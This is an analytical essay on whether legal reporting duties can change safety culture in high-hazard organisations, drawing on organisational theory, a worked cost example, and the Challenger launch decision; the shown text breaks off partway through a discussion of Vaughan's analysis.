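# Whether reporting obligations can change safety culture in high-hazard organisations

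## What safety culture is and what a reporting duty requires

Safety culture is the set of shared assumptions, priorities and habits that determine how an organisation treats danger when safety competes with other goals, such as output, cost or a deadline. The term began in the nuclear industry and has since spread to aviation, oil and gas, hospitals and other fields where a mistake can kill many people. Lawmakers care about it because inquiries into major accidents have often found that people inside the organisation knew of the danger beforehand and that their superiors overruled or ignored them. A common response is the reporting obligation, a legal duty to tell a regulator, the public or affected people about incidents, hazards or risk assessments. Some laws add a duty to act, which requires the organisation to resolve a safety finding or justify in writing why it has not. Reporting obligations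 continue to spread to new industries. For example, California's SB 53, passed in 2025, requires developers of the most capable AI models to report certain incidents to the state. Such laws can make an organisation send reports, but it is harder to tell whether they can change how it weighs danger when no outsider is checking.

### Origins of the term

The International Nuclear Safety Advisory Group, which advises the head of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), introduced the phrase "safety culture" in its 1986 report on the Chernobyl accident. The phrase caught on before its meaning was settled. Five years later, in the IAEA's *Safety Culture* (1991), the group defined it as the "assembly of characteristics and attitudes in organizations and individuals" that gives nuclear safety issues, as an overriding priority, the attention they deserve. The IAEA's 2016 wording, reproduced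 in ICRPaedia's *Safety culture* (2019), covers protection and safety in general, not just nuclear plants.

The IAEA definition describes only a good safety culture. Under the neutral definition given at the start, every organisation has a safety culture, good or bad. Researchers have never agreed on one meaning. In *Issues and complexities in safety culture assessment in healthcare*, Ellis, Falkland and colleagues (2023) report more than 51 distinct definitions and repeat a complaint that the concept has "the definitional precision of a cloud".

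The nuclear advisers added to their definition a caution that good practices are "not sufficient if applied mechanically" and that people must also work with alertness, sound judgement and a sense of accountability. A statute can prescribe the practices, but it has much less influence over how alert people are.

### Three levels of culture, and safety climate

Edgar Schein, an organisational psychologist at MIT, gave the most widely used account of why culture is hard to reach from outside. In *Organizational Culture and Leadership* (2010), he separates three levels of culture. Visible practices, which he calls artifacts, are everything an observer can see or hear, including buildings, rituals, organisation charts, written procedures and everyday behaviour. Stated values are what members say they believe in. Underlying assumptions are beliefs that members take so much for granted that they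 no longer notice holding them. An assumption begins as a proposal. For example, a manager claims that a certain course of action works, the group tries it and it succeeds, and after enough successes people forget that it was ever open to debate.

The IAEA's *Safety culture in nuclear installations* (2002) applies the scheme to safety, with examples at each level. A ceremony for safety awards is a visible practice, "Safety is the top priority" is a stated value, and "Risks have to be taken to achieve targets" is an underlying assumption. The examples do not come from one company, but one company could have all three, and people there would act on the assumption when the schedule slipped.

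Nearly everything a reporting duty directly requires (forms, deadlines, filings, a named responsible officer) is at the level of visible practices, which Schein warns is easy to observe and hard to decipher. He notes that the Egyptians and the Maya both built pyramids, but the Egyptians used them as tombs, while the Maya used them as both tombs and temples. Similarly, many incident reports may come from a workforce that trusts its managers or from one that reports everything to avoid blame.

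Underlying assumptions are also the slowest part of a culture to change. According to Schein, questioning them makes people anxious, and people tend to reinterpret events to fit an assumption before they will give it up. A review hosted by the NRC, the American nuclear regulator, likewise describes the deeper levels of culture as the most powerful barriers to change. In *Developing Safety Culture in Nuclear Activities* (1998), the IAEA expected such change to be "evolutionary rather than revolutionary". But Schein argued in *National and Occupational Culture Factors in Safety Culture* (2014) that when executives, designers and operators work together on the risks that worry them most, the new behaviour can become habitual and eventually part of the culture. He doubted that a large organisation has a single safety culture. Executives attend mostly to finances, engineers to designing human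 error out of the system, and operators to each day's surprises, and each group has its own assumptions about what is safe enough.

Safety climate is what staff say in surveys about how safety is treated at work. The psychologist Dov Zohar introduced the idea, which is older than safety culture. *A Safety Climate Framework for Improving Health and Safety* describes his aim as turning attention from careless workers to what management could improve. Climate is measured at one moment, while culture is more permanent, and people are more conscious of climate than of culture. Researchers usually measure climate in place of culture because they can do so with a questionnaire. However, *The Safety Attitudes Questionnaire*, a paper on one of the most widely used hospital surveys, states that surveys generally cannot measure the other aspects of culture, such as behaviour, values and competencies.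 Many researchers use the two terms interchangeably, so a study with "safety culture" in its title may have measured only climate.

### What a good safety culture contains

In his 1997 book *Managing the Risks of Organizational Accidents*, the British psychologist James Reason divided the ideal safety culture into five parts. In an informed culture, the people who run a hazardous system know its current weak points. This requires a reporting culture, in which staff volunteer their own errors and near misses (events that could have caused harm but did not). Staff will do that only in a just culture, where they can report honest errors without punishment but still face discipline for recklessness. In a flexible culture, decisions pass to whoever understands the problem when conditions become unusual. In a learning culture, the organisation draws the right conclusions from what has gone wrong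 and makes the necessary changes.

The just-culture idea already appears in the IAEA report of 1991. The report recommends that managers should treat errors mainly as a source of experience and discipline gross negligence or repeated deficiency, but never in a way that would "encourage the concealment of errors".

Reason's scheme shows a weakness in any duty that binds only the company. A company can report only what it knows, and much of what it knows about its hazards comes from employees who could have kept quiet. The law can require a company to file a report within 15 days of discovering a fault, but the company may never discover it if the technician who noticed it says nothing.

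### Failures of culture and failures of knowledge

In a culture-level failure, people go ahead despite a known risk because of shared habits and priorities. This differs from a failure of knowledge, in which the organisation lacked the information, and from a single person's slip. Suppose engineers at a chemical plant find that a relief valve sticks in cold weather, but the managers run the plant through the winter because the valve has stuck before without harm and a shutdown would lose them a contract. If the valve then sticks and the plant explodes, that is a culture-level failure. It would have been a failure of knowledge if nobody had ever tested the valve in the cold.

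The managers' reasoning in that example illustrates normalisation of deviance, the gradual acceptance of a warning sign as normal because earlier occurrences did no harm. The sociologist Diane Vaughan coined the phrase in her study of the decision to launch the space shuttle Challenger. Each uneventful winter looks like evidence that the valve is safe, so the standard slips without anyone deciding to lower it. A milder form occurs in ordinary workplaces. *Safety culture*, from the British engineering institution the IET, describes staff at various levels who knowingly ignore a hazard, either because it has become "custom and practice" or because they expect that raising it would be unwelcome and change nothing.

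Both kinds of failure preceded the Chernobyl accident. The nuclear advisers wrote a second IAEA report on the accident in 1992, after new information had come to light. The emergency shutdown rods in that type of reactor had a design fault that could briefly raise the power when the rods entered the core from a fully withdrawn position. Soviet specialists identified the effect at the Ignalina plant in Lithuania in 1983. The chief design engineer informed the other plants with such reactors and said he would correct the design, but he made no changes, and the plants did not adopt the operating precautions he had recommended. The belief that the dangerous conditions would never occur was apparently widespread, but in April 1986 they occurred in almost every detail. The Chernobyl operators also knew nothing of the nature and causes of a 1975 accident in a similar reactor at Leningrad, because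 the operating organisations did not exchange such information.

A duty to share accident reports could have dealt with the ignorance about the Leningrad accident. It would have done little about the control rods, because the industry had been warned about them three years before the explosion but nobody was obliged to fix them. However, the failure to know and the failure to act are not entirely separate. The advisers also judged that the designers, operators and regulators who received the warnings had not fully understood their significance, and an organisation that cares little about a hazard has little reason to study it closely.

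### A ladder of duties

Laws called reporting requirements differ greatly in what they require. The table ranks the main duties by how much they require and applies each to the invented valve. The last column shows what the company could still do without breaching that duty.

| Duty | Example | What the company could still do |
|---|---|---|
| Report harm after the event | The valve fails and injures two workers, and the company notifies the regulator the next day. | Stay silent about every warning before the injury |
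| Report near misses and test results | The company reports that the valve stuck in a winter test, although nobody was hurt. | Keep running the plant with the same valve |
| File regular risk assessments | Each year the company submits an analysis of how the vessel could burst and how likely that is. | Judge the risk acceptable by its own standard |
| Resolve findings or justify in writing why not | The company replaces the valve by a set date or signs a statement of its reasons for keeping it. | Sign a poor justification, if nobody reviews it |
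| Protect or oblige individual staff who escalate a concern | The company may not dismiss the engineer who takes the test result to the regulator, or the law requires her to take it there. | Hear the engineer out and carry on |

The more demanding duties regulate more of an organisation's decision-making. A duty to report harm applies only after an accident, so it does not govern the choices that came before. A duty to resolve findings requires someone to decide what to do about each one and to put their name to the decision. Protection for individual staff works somewhat differently, because it gives them a way to bypass managers who would prefer that a finding went no further. Statutes usually combine several of these requirements.

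A duty's place on the ladder doesn't show how well it works in practice. After Chernobyl, governments negotiated an agreement requiring states to give early warning of nuclear accidents, which is a duty to report harm. A Soviet deputy premier indicated that, even if the agreement had been in force, Moscow might not have disclosed the accident any sooner than it did, two and a half days late (Los Angeles Times, 1986). The IAEA advisers also found that Soviet regulations seemed to contain many of the requirements of a good safety culture, but that nobody enforced them.

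### Three outcomes and the evidence for them

A reporting duty may produce more reports, safer decisions or a changed culture, but success at one is weak evidence of success at the others.

A rise in the number of reports may mean that staff have become more willing to speak up or that more is going wrong. The mix of reports is more informative than the total. The IAEA advisers regarded the reporting of errors without apparent important consequences as a good sign of attitudes. An increase in reports of harmless events, while actual harm holds steady or falls, therefore suggests that staff have become more willing to report.

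Evidence of safer decisions would come from how the organisation responds to findings: faster repairs, a shorter backlog of safety work, less time with safety systems out of service, and production halted because of a warning. A fall in major accidents would be the most direct evidence, but they are so rare that a badly run plant can go for decades without one. Counts of everyday injuries are a poor substitute, since a company can prevent falls on the stairs while its relief valves deteriorate.

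Evidence that a culture has changed must show that its underlying assumptions have changed. Schein suggests watching how a group trains its newcomers and which behaviour it punishes at once. He also describes a consultant who asks groups of workers which rules matter, when it is acceptable to break them, and why. Their reasons reveal their assumptions. Other good evidence would be safer choices on matters that the law does not cover, or choices that stay safe after the regulator's attention has moved on. A company can make safer decisions without changing its culture, simply because it fears a fine. The IAEA report of 1998 calls this the first stage of development, at which an organisation sees safety as an external requirement. People living near the company's plant may be satisfied with that for as long as enforcement lasts.

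The evidence on these outcomes is uneven. Theory can show how a duty might work or backfire, but not how large either effect is. Disaster inquiries can compel testimony and read internal documents, so they give the closest view of how people overrode a warning. But they work backwards from a known catastrophe and rarely examine similar organisations that had no accident. Their conclusions also depend on what witnesses disclose. In 1986 the nuclear advisers largely accepted the Soviet account of Chernobyl, which put almost all the blame on the operators. Six years later they shifted much of the blame to the reactor's design and the regulatory system.

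Regulatory records can cover decades of findings and repairs, but technology, ownership and management also change over that time, and their effects are hard to separate. Statistical studies come closest to isolating a law's effect, by comparing organisations under a reporting duty with similar ones outside it. They measure outcomes that can be counted, such as injuries or violations, and seldom measure people's assumptions. Evaluations of particular schemes can trace what happened to a report after it was filed, including whether it led to a change, but many have no comparison group.

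Staff surveys are the only one of these sources that collects answers directly from large numbers of employees, and they measure climate. Ellis and colleagues count at least 220 different questionnaires across industries, with no agreement on which is best. Results also depend on the scoring method. In one French university hospital, changing it raised the weakest department's teamwork result by more than 10 per cent. Some researchers consider a survey with a response rate below 60 per cent a measure of only opinion, because staff who do not answer may differ systematically from those who do.

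## Theories of how a duty to report could change a culture, or fail to

Anyone who expects a reporting duty to change a culture has to explain how filing reports could change people's underlying assumptions. Some sociologists think that what people have to do every day eventually changes what they believe. Others expect an organisation to send in the reports and otherwise carry on as before. Most of this work is about organisations in general, so applying it to reporting laws involves some inference.

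### Practices first, values later

Andrew Hopkins, an Australian sociologist who studies industrial disasters, argues that organisations should change what people do and let their values follow. Hopkins (2018), in *The Use and Abuse of “Culture”*, defines a group's culture as its collective practices, or "the way we do things around here". Managers can change practices directly, through rules, supervision and rewards, but they can't change values this way. People feel tension when they act in one way and believe another, though, and their beliefs tend to shift towards their behaviour. His example is seat belts, which few people wore until governments made them compulsory and fined those who refused. People then began wearing them, and over time most came to believe that it was a good idea.

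James Reason similarly thought that managers could "socially engineer" a safety culture by identifying its components and putting them in place, although many people talk as if it required something like a religious conversion.

Hopkins traces practices in turn to structure, meaning who reports to whom, what the organisation measures and whom it rewards or penalises. SafetyAtWorkBlog's *Hopkins challenges safety culture advocates to look at structure* (2019) quotes his 2019 book on the subject, which claims that structure determines culture "to a large extent". A culture may need a lot of structure to support it. For example, an inquiry into a fatal rail crash near Sydney in 1999 found that a culture of punctuality had encouraged drivers to speed. Senior managers received figures on late trains twice a day, the railway penalised drivers who missed their schedules, and many staff had no job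 except keeping trains on time. Hopkins thinks a company can build similar structures for safety. He cites BP, which after its 2010 blowout in the Gulf of Mexico gave each business unit a safety manager who did not answer to the unit's head.

In this theory, law works by influencing senior executives. Leaders build structures for the outcomes they care about, and what they care about depends partly on regulators, public opinion and the threat of prosecution. Hopkins notes that many chief executives now profess a passion for safety that their predecessors two generations ago apparently lacked. He thinks this is because society has become less forgiving of accidents, and doubts that today's executives are better people.

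Hopkins also thinks that culture can change quickly once managers face real consequences. Shell, worried by the death rate in Korean shipyards, insisted that a yard building its vessels dismiss managers when workers died. Hopkins describes the improvement as dramatic, but he gives no figures and has no similar yard for comparison. Dismissal also suits deaths better than near misses, because near misses are easier to hide, and a manager who would lose his job over one could keep quiet about it.

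### Records, costs and standing

A reporting duty could supply a structure of the kind Hopkins describes: a written record. Without one, a manager can overrule an engineer in conversation, and after an accident it may be impossible to prove what the manager knew. A duty to report puts the warning on file, and a duty to act adds the decision and the name of whoever made it. A manager who proceeds despite the warning risks his career, and the company risks heavier damages.

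*Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026), a paper on what AI developers could learn from past disasters, describes an arrangement of this kind at large internet companies. Site reliability engineers, who keep online services running, agree with managers in advance how much failure a service may have. If the service exceeds that limit, the launch of new features can be delayed. Leaders often keep the power to override the rule, but using it is deliberately burdensome and requires a review afterwards. The companies accept this because failures lose them money and damage their reputations. Kroll and colleagues argue that where safety conflicts with a firm's own interests, the commitment has to come from outside forces such as regulation.

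A legal duty to report also gives standing to the people who find hazards. In *Taming Prometheus*, the MIT sociologist Susan Silbey (2009) observes that junior staff often hold critical information but cannot persuade those above them that it is credible or relevant. Under a legal duty, an engineer who wants to pass on a bad test result does not have to rely on her manager's goodwill, because the law requires the company to report it and the manager is also at legal risk if he refuses.

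A job title alone gives a safety officer little standing. Kroll and colleagues argue that an internal critic needs independence, access to information, protection from retaliation and influence over decisions. They cite experiments in which researchers asked one member of a team to play devil's advocate. This had little effect when the dissent was not authentic or when the others saw it as a procedural exercise. A law that only required companies to appoint a safety officer could therefore create an official dissenter whom colleagues ignore.

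### Procedures for outsiders to see

An older body of theory predicts that organisations will take on such duties without changing much. In *Institutionalized Organizations*, Meyer and Rowan (1977) argue that many organisations have formal structures that do not govern the work, partly because outsiders expect them to have certain departments, plans and procedures. Having these brings legitimacy and resources, whether or not they improve the work.

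General rules often fit particular tasks badly, and checking closely whether work follows them would only expose the mismatch. Managers instead keep the formal procedures in place for outsiders to see while the work goes on unchanged, which Meyer and Rowan call decoupling. Goals become vague, inspections become ceremonial, and performance data disappear from view. Meyer and Rowan's examples include hospitals that try to ignore their cure rates and schools that play down measures of achievement. Government agencies and accrediting bodies often cooperate by accepting an organisation's credentials at face value, because that is easier and more stable than inspecting it.

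In Meyer and Rowan's account, people in a decoupled organisation assume their colleagues are acting in good faith, and this confidence may help them do the job well. A company could therefore comply sincerely with a reporting duty and still be decoupled. Its safety department would write accurate reports, but its project managers would plan their schedules without reading them.

Meyer and Rowan argue that decoupling, a gap between an organisation's formal structure and its actual work, is more likely where outsiders cannot evaluate the output. Where buyers can easily judge a product, an organisation has to match its structure to its work. Protection against rare catastrophes is hard to evaluate, so by that reasoning high-hazard companies are fairly prone to decoupling, although the theory's main examples are schools, hospitals and public services.

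Checking the procedures more often may not help. Power (1999) argues in *The Audit Society* that audits cannot easily do what people expect of them, and that they impose values of their own, often with harmful side effects on the audited organisation. An auditor can confirm that all the safety forms arrived on time, but it is much harder to find out whether the engineers felt free to fill them in honestly. A company that wants a clean audit will therefore concentrate on submitting the forms on time.

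The sociologist Lauren Edelman studied a legal version of the same problem, symbolic compliance, in which an organisation shows outward signs of obeying a law without reducing the harm the law is meant to prevent. Kroll and colleagues cite her work when they describe organisations that meet a requirement for structures against sexual harassment with the bare minimum of documents.

Hopkins can accept much of this. His university put up signs telling cyclists to dismount, but nobody does and nothing happens to them, so he concludes that dismounting is not part of the culture. He argues that a rule becomes a practice only when people react to a breach. Power has also qualified the pessimistic reading of his work, finding in *Modelling the microfoundations of the audit society* (2021) that auditing does not inherently undermine an organisation's values and may strengthen them.

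Sceptics can fairly reply that a police officer can see whether a driver is wearing a seat belt, but a regulator cannot see a finding that a company never reported. The seat-belt example therefore gives stronger support to duties whose breach an inspector can detect, such as running a specified test or repairing a fault by a set date, than to a duty to volunteer bad news.

Long experience of safety law also gives some reason for caution. In Kerin's *Flixborough 50 Years On*, an interview about the 1974 explosion at an English chemical works, Hopkins says the disaster showed the British government the need for a new kind of regulation, under which companies would have to analyse all their major accident risks. According to the article's subtitle, legislation has since been transformed, "organisations not so much".

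### Whether anyone can install a culture

Silbey's objection is more basic, because she doubts that anyone can install a safety culture. She finds three ideas of culture in writing on safety. Some authors treat it as a set of attitudes that cause behaviour, and others as a product of good organisational design. Silbey favours the third, that culture emerges from what people do together and keeps changing as they do it, so managers can influence it but cannot determine what it becomes.

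She also objects that power, conflicting interests and inequality hardly appear in the literature promoting safety culture. Its writers tend to assume that everyone in a company benefits from safety in the same way, although the people who bear the risk are often not the people who profit from taking it. When researchers then measure culture through individual attitudes, responsibility shifts towards the workers with the least authority. Myers, Nyce and Dekker (2016) similarly worry that narrowing the study of culture to "safety culture" loses much of the concept's analytical rigour.

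Kroll and colleagues repeat Silbey's warning that engineers tend to treat culture like an operating system. In their view, culture can make it legitimate for a junior pilot to override a senior one. But the override will hold only if the organisation has already decided to accept a short-term loss to avoid a catastrophe. Otherwise, people will argue over each warning from scratch, and the person who raised it will usually be the weaker party.

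Hopkins replies that this debate confuses what culture is with where it comes from. Suppose workers on a building site always wear hard hats but ignore the rule on wearing harnesses at height. Management probably created the first practice, and the workers probably developed the second themselves. How far leaders can shape a group's practices is therefore a question to investigate case by case.

This is a reasonable reply to the claim that nobody can engineer culture, but it does not address Silbey's point about power, on which the two are closer than they seem. Hopkins's best examples, the shipyard and BP's independent safety managers, both shifted power away from the people running the work. Silbey credits the older system of regulation, insurance and liability with creating interests that countered risk. Her argument is therefore much stronger against a law that requires a company to run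 a safety-culture programme than against one that lets an engineer report directly to the regulator.

### Three ways a duty can backfire

A duty to report can also make an organisation less safe, most simply because people stop looking for what they would have to report. Most reporting duties apply only to what a company knows, so the company can reduce its obligations by running fewer tests, or by asking a consultant to give advice by telephone and write nothing down. Fear of exposure can have a similar effect even without a legal duty. Silbey recounts how the political scientist Scott Sagan searched formerly classified archives for near misses with American nuclear weapons. Rivalry between military services and fear of publicity had led people to hide information about what went wrong, and Sagan found no learning from one incident to the next.

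People can also avoid reporting a finding by classifying it below the threshold. If the law requires a report whenever a valve takes more than five seconds to close, a technician may record a doubtful reading as 4.9. An analyst can get the same result by changing the assumptions behind a calculation. In Kroll and colleagues' account of Silicon Valley Bank, the bank's own risk department ran a stress test that showed rising interest rates would endanger its bonds, then changed core assumptions in its model. About two and a half years later, the bank sold bonds at a loss, and the run that followed destroyed it. A company could use the same method to avoid a reporting threshold, although the risk department was not doing so.

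Serious reports can also get lost among trivial ones. If the law penalises companies for failing to report but not for reporting too much, a cautious lawyer will advise the company to report everything. Suppose a regulator can read 200 reports a year closely and receives 200, of which 20 are serious. If fear of penalties raises the total to 4,000 but adds no serious ones, staff who pick 200 at random will read one serious report on average. Kroll and colleagues warn that a large volume of irrelevant and incorrect documents can be worse than none, and that some organisations use disclosure to obscure information.

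Remedies for these problems can conflict, because a precise threshold makes it easier for people to stay just below it and a vague one encourages them to report everything. A duty to carry out specified tests deals with wilful ignorance more directly, since an inspector can check whether the tests were done.

### Warnings that no longer look abnormal

All three of those problems involve people who know, or could easily find out, that something is wrong. Normalisation of deviance is harder for the law to address because people no longer think anything is wrong. Silbey emphasises that in Diane Vaughan's research, staff interpret odd events as examples of something familiar, as everyone does in ordinary work, and that hidden information is not the main problem. A law that requires them to report anything "unusual" or "unexpected" relies on their judgement of what is normal, which has already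 shifted. Higher fines will not help, since a fine deters only people who realise they are withholding something.

Silbey summarises an extreme case that the sociologist Thomas Beamish studied, in which oil leaked into the Guadalupe Dunes on the Californian coast for 38 years. The leak was routine at the oil field, and the agencies that dealt with pollution expected sudden, dramatic spills and had no category for a slow one. They ignored the leak from the 1950s until the 1990s, when oil began to appear in the nearby ocean.

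A reporting trigger that does not depend on judgement avoids part of this difficulty. In air traffic control, a "breakdown of separation" occurs when two aircraft come closer than a set distance, even if neither was in real danger. According to Decomworld (2014), controllers record and study every breakdown and closely analyse any change in the rate. A harmless breakdown therefore still counts as a failure, however many have come before it. Silbey reports that Vaughan's comparison of air traffic control with NASA found that controllers, unlike NASA staff, habitually discussed even the smallest mishaps openly, and that this made them better at scrutinising their own work.

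However, people can only set triggers for hazards they have thought of. American planners wrote at least ten scenarios in which a common fault might detonate a nuclear weapon by accident. None matched what happened in 1968, when a bomber carrying four nuclear weapons crashed near Thule air base in Greenland, though there was no nuclear explosion. A duty with fixed triggers would therefore still need a way for staff to report hazards the rules do not cover, which would again depend on their judgement.

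### A worked example

A hypothetical manager learns of a fault just before a project is due to start. Waiting for a repair would cost the company $20 million. Going ahead carries a 2 per cent chance of an accident that would cost $500 million, an expected loss of $10 million. The manager cares only about expected cost, so he goes ahead.

A new law then requires the company to report such faults. The fine for concealment is $1 million, the maximum penalty under California's SB 53, and the regulator detects concealment half the time. If the manager reports the fault, the regulator stops the work with probability *h*, and the company bears the cost of delay. Otherwise the project goes ahead with the same risk as before.

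| Choice | Calculation | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|
| Wait for the repair | Fixed cost | $20 million |
| Conceal the fault and proceed | 2% × $500 million + 50% × $1 million | $10.5 million |
| Report the fault and try to proceed | *h* × $20 million + (1 − *h*) × $10 million | $10 million + *h* × $10 million |

The fine adds only half a million dollars to the cost of concealment, so reporting costs the same as concealment when *h* is 5 per cent and more when *h* is higher. If the regulator would stop the work half the time, reporting would cost $15 million, and the fine would have to exceed $10 million before the manager preferred to report. If the chance of detection were 10 per cent instead of 50, the fine would have to exceed $50 million.

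A regulator who can stop dangerous work therefore gives companies a stronger reason to hide it, unless penalties or the chance of detection rise as well. If the regulator rarely stops work, the law would produce many reports but hardly any safer decisions. When *h* is 4 per cent, for example, the manager reports because reporting costs only $10.4 million, but the work still goes ahead 96 times out of 100.

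A written record could have a larger effect than the fine. Suppose proof of a deliberate override would double the company's loss from an accident to $1 billion, through higher damages and lost business. The expected loss from proceeding would then rise to $20 million, the same as the cost of waiting. Adding even the small expected fine would make concealment more expensive than the repair.

This works only if the manager cannot stop the record from being made. If he can keep the warning from being written down, concealment still costs $10.5 million, and the threat of a record gives him another reason to stay silent. Someone else, such as the engineer who found the fault, would need the power to create the record, which is why her standing matters.

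The calculation includes only what the company would pay, although the public's losses from an accident may be far larger. It assumes that the 2 per cent chance is known. A manager who had seen the same fault pass harmlessly many times might put the chance at 0.5 per cent, and then even a $1 billion loss would give an expected cost of only $5 million. The calculation also omits managers' concern for their own careers, which a missed deadline may hurt sooner than a rare accident would.

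Above all, the example leaves out culture. The manager works out the cost of each option, but when a failure is cultural, people may never make that calculation. In a different culture, he might refuse to risk other people's lives whatever the figures were, or the engineer might report the fault without consulting him. The example also cannot test Hopkins's main claim, that repeated compliance changes what people want, because the manager's preferences never change.

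### Predictions that separate the two sides

Both sides would expect more reports soon after a law takes effect, and safer decisions in the cases a strict regulator examines. They disagree about what people do when a safer choice is expensive and nobody outside the organisation is likely to notice.

| What to observe | If the duty changes the culture | If the organisation decouples |
|---|---|---|
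| Testing | Staff keep looking for hazards, including expensive ones | Tests likely to produce reportable findings become rarer |
| Classification | Severity ratings agree with those of independent reviewers | Findings cluster just below the reporting threshold |
| Response to reports | Managers repair faults sooner and sometimes stop production | Reports accumulate while schedules and repair times stay the same |
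| Hazards outside the law | Decisions become safer there too | Only the regulated hazards receive more attention |
| Weaker enforcement | The new habits last | Old practices return |

Comparing companies under the same law would also help test the arguments of Silbey and of Kroll and colleagues. If power matters as much as they think, the duty will change culture most where safety staff can stop work without losing their jobs, and little where staff can only write reports.

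## What inquiries found at NASA and BP, and what followed

NASA and BP each had a second disaster after a major inquiry had examined the first and recommended reforms. NASA lost the space shuttles Challenger in 1986 and Columbia in 2003. An explosion at BP's Texas City refinery killed 15 workers in 2005, and a blowout on the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig killed 11 in 2010. These pairs are useful for judging reforms because the later investigators could check what had become of the earlier recommendations.

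### The decision to launch Challenger

Two rubber O-rings, a primary and a backup, sealed each joint between segments of the shuttle's booster rockets against burning gas. Morton Thiokol built the boosters under the supervision of NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident (1986), known as the Rogers Commission, traced the joint's weakness back to a 1977 test in which the joint opened under pressure instead of closing. A Marshall engineer reported that leaving the design unchanged was "unacceptable". His branch chief then signed two memos objecting to the design, but the Commission found no reply to either.

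Hot gas first damaged an O-ring in flight in 1981, on the shuttle's second mission. By the end of 1982 Marshall had accepted that the backup ring was unreliable once pressure built up in the motor. In January 1985 a shuttle took off with its O-rings at 53°F (12°C), the coldest launch until then, and gas got past a primary ring and blackened the grease behind it. That July a Thiokol engineer, Roger Boisjoly, warned his vice president for engineering that a similar failure could destroy a shuttle and kill its crew.

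On the afternoon of 27 January 1986, Thiokol's engineers learned that the temperature at Challenger's launch the next morning would be about 26°F (−3°C). The Rogers Commission reconstructed the next few hours from testimony. At 5.45 p.m. Eastern time, Thiokol told Marshall by telephone that it was worried about the seals and thought the launch should be delayed. Marshall's deputy shuttle manager suggested alerting Arnold Aldrich, who ran the whole shuttle programme from Houston, but the deputy's superior, Stanley Reinartz, decided not to.

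A longer telephone conference began at 8.45 p.m. Robert Lund, Thiokol's vice president for engineering, recommended against launching below 53°F. George Hardy, a senior Marshall engineer, said he was "appalled" but would not launch against the contractor's advice. Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the booster project, objected that Thiokol was proposing a new launch rule on the eve of a flight and that the rule might ground the shuttle until April. Someone pointed out that gas had also leaked on a flight at 75°F. The others asked Boisjoly to quantify his concern, but he could not.

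Thiokol's managers asked for five minutes in private and took about thirty. Boisjoly and a colleague, Arnold Thompson, kept objecting until they saw that nobody was listening. A senior vice president then told Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Lund and three other managers made the decision without the engineers, and at about 11 p.m. Thiokol recommended launching. Lund testified that the company had always had to show Marshall that its boosters were ready to fly. That evening, he said, he and his colleagues had ended up trying to prove that the booster would fail, and they couldn't.

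Mulloy and Reinartz telephoned Aldrich at about 11.30 p.m. to discuss the ships that would recover the boosters, but they did not mention the argument over the O-rings. Aldrich, the launch director and the head of space flight at NASA headquarters all testified that they had not known of Thiokol's objections. A joint in the right booster leaked the next morning, and Challenger broke up 73 seconds after launch, killing all seven people on board.

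The evidence about cold was stronger than anyone on the call realised. The managers had compared only the flights with damaged rings, which showed no clear pattern. When the Commission added the undamaged flights, it found damage on all four flights at 63°F or below and on only three of the 20 at 66°F or above. If temperature made no difference, the chance that the four coldest flights would all be among the seven damaged ones is about 1 in 300. That figure somewhat overstates the evidence, because the Commission chose its dividing line after seeing the results. Even so, NASA and Thiokol already had all the data needed for the comparison. Challenger was therefore partly a failure of knowledge, but the managers had also dismissed the engineers who came closest to understanding the effect of cold.

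### The "silent safety program"

The Rogers Commission called one of its chapters "The Silent Safety Program" because, in many hours of testimony, no witness had mentioned NASA's safety staff. Nobody had thought to invite any safety staff to the conference with Thiokol. Safety offices at Marshall and at the Kennedy launch site in Florida answered to the managers whose work they were supposed to check. The chief engineer at headquarters, who was responsible for safety across the agency, had a staff of 20. One of them spent a quarter of his time on the shuttle's reliability and quality, and another spent a tenth.

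NASA had also recently weakened its internal duty to report. Until 1983, project offices such as Marshall's had to tell the programme managers in Houston about all problems and trends affecting flight-critical hardware. NASA then limited the requirement to problems with hardware that several parts of the shuttle shared or with the connections between parts. Houston's director of safety submitted the change, and later said the old requirements had not been productive once the shuttle was in regular operation. None of Marshall's monthly problem reports for 1984 and 1985 went to the programme's management.

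This is fairly good evidence that a reporting duty affects what gets reported, because the reports stopped reaching Houston when the duty lapsed. But Marshall's staff did not fulfil other duties that remained in force. Projects had to log every flight anomaly for review in Houston, but the booster project did not log O-ring erosion because it did not class it as an anomaly. Projects also had to tell Houston about any launch constraint, a safety problem serious enough to justify not launching. Mulloy imposed one in July 1985 after inspectors found that a primary ring had never sealed. He then waived it six times in a row before Challenger's last flight, and nobody told Houston.

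In December 1985, according to Thiokol's Brian Russell, Marshall wanted to clear old problems from its tracking system. Thiokol asked Marshall to close the O-ring problem, although a team was still looking for a solution. When the Commission asked Russell why, he replied, "Because I was asked to do it." Five days before the launch, someone at Marshall entered the problem as closed. Mulloy testified that the entry was a mistake, but because of it, the launch constraint did not come up in Challenger's readiness review.

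Some of the information did reach NASA headquarters. In August 1985 Marshall and Thiokol briefed officials there on the history of O-ring damage and advised that it was safe to keep flying while they worked on a repair. The Commission judged this history detailed enough to require corrective action before the next flight, but the flights continued. This weakens the Commission's claim that the launch would have been highly unlikely if the decision-makers had known all the facts. Several officials testified that they would have stopped it, but it would have been hard for them to say anything else after seven people had died.

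### Vaughan's rival explanation

In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), Diane Vaughan, the sociologist who coined "normalisation of deviance", concluded that NASA managers had largely followed safety rules. She had begun her research expecting to find that they had broken them under pressure to meet the schedule. Whenever O-ring damage appeared, engineers analysed it, calculated a margin of safety and recorded the risk as acceptable through the official procedure. In March 1984, for example, they calculated that gas could erode a ring by at most 0.090 inches. A test ring with 0.095 inches cut away had still sealed, so they approved the next flight with a margin of about 5 per cent. A year later a ring in another joint lost 0.171 inches. Engineers attributed this to a leak test that had failed to reveal a bad seal. They raised the test pressure, and flights continued.

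Vaughan explains the conference before the launch in the same way. NASA's engineering rules required numbers, and Thiokol's engineers had few numbers to support a limit they had never asked for before. Mulloy thought he had no duty to tell Aldrich because the launch did not break any formal temperature limit for the joint and the project had settled the matter at its own level.

She also describes how an organisation can lose information without anyone hiding it. According to *Critical Issues in the History of Spaceflight*, a NASA history volume, her term for this failure of communication between layers of the agency is "structural secrecy". After the cold flight of January 1985, for example, Mulloy took an 18-page analysis, including a warning about low temperature, to a review at Marshall's level. Only a single page on the matter reached headquarters, and it called the risk acceptable and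 did not mention temperature.

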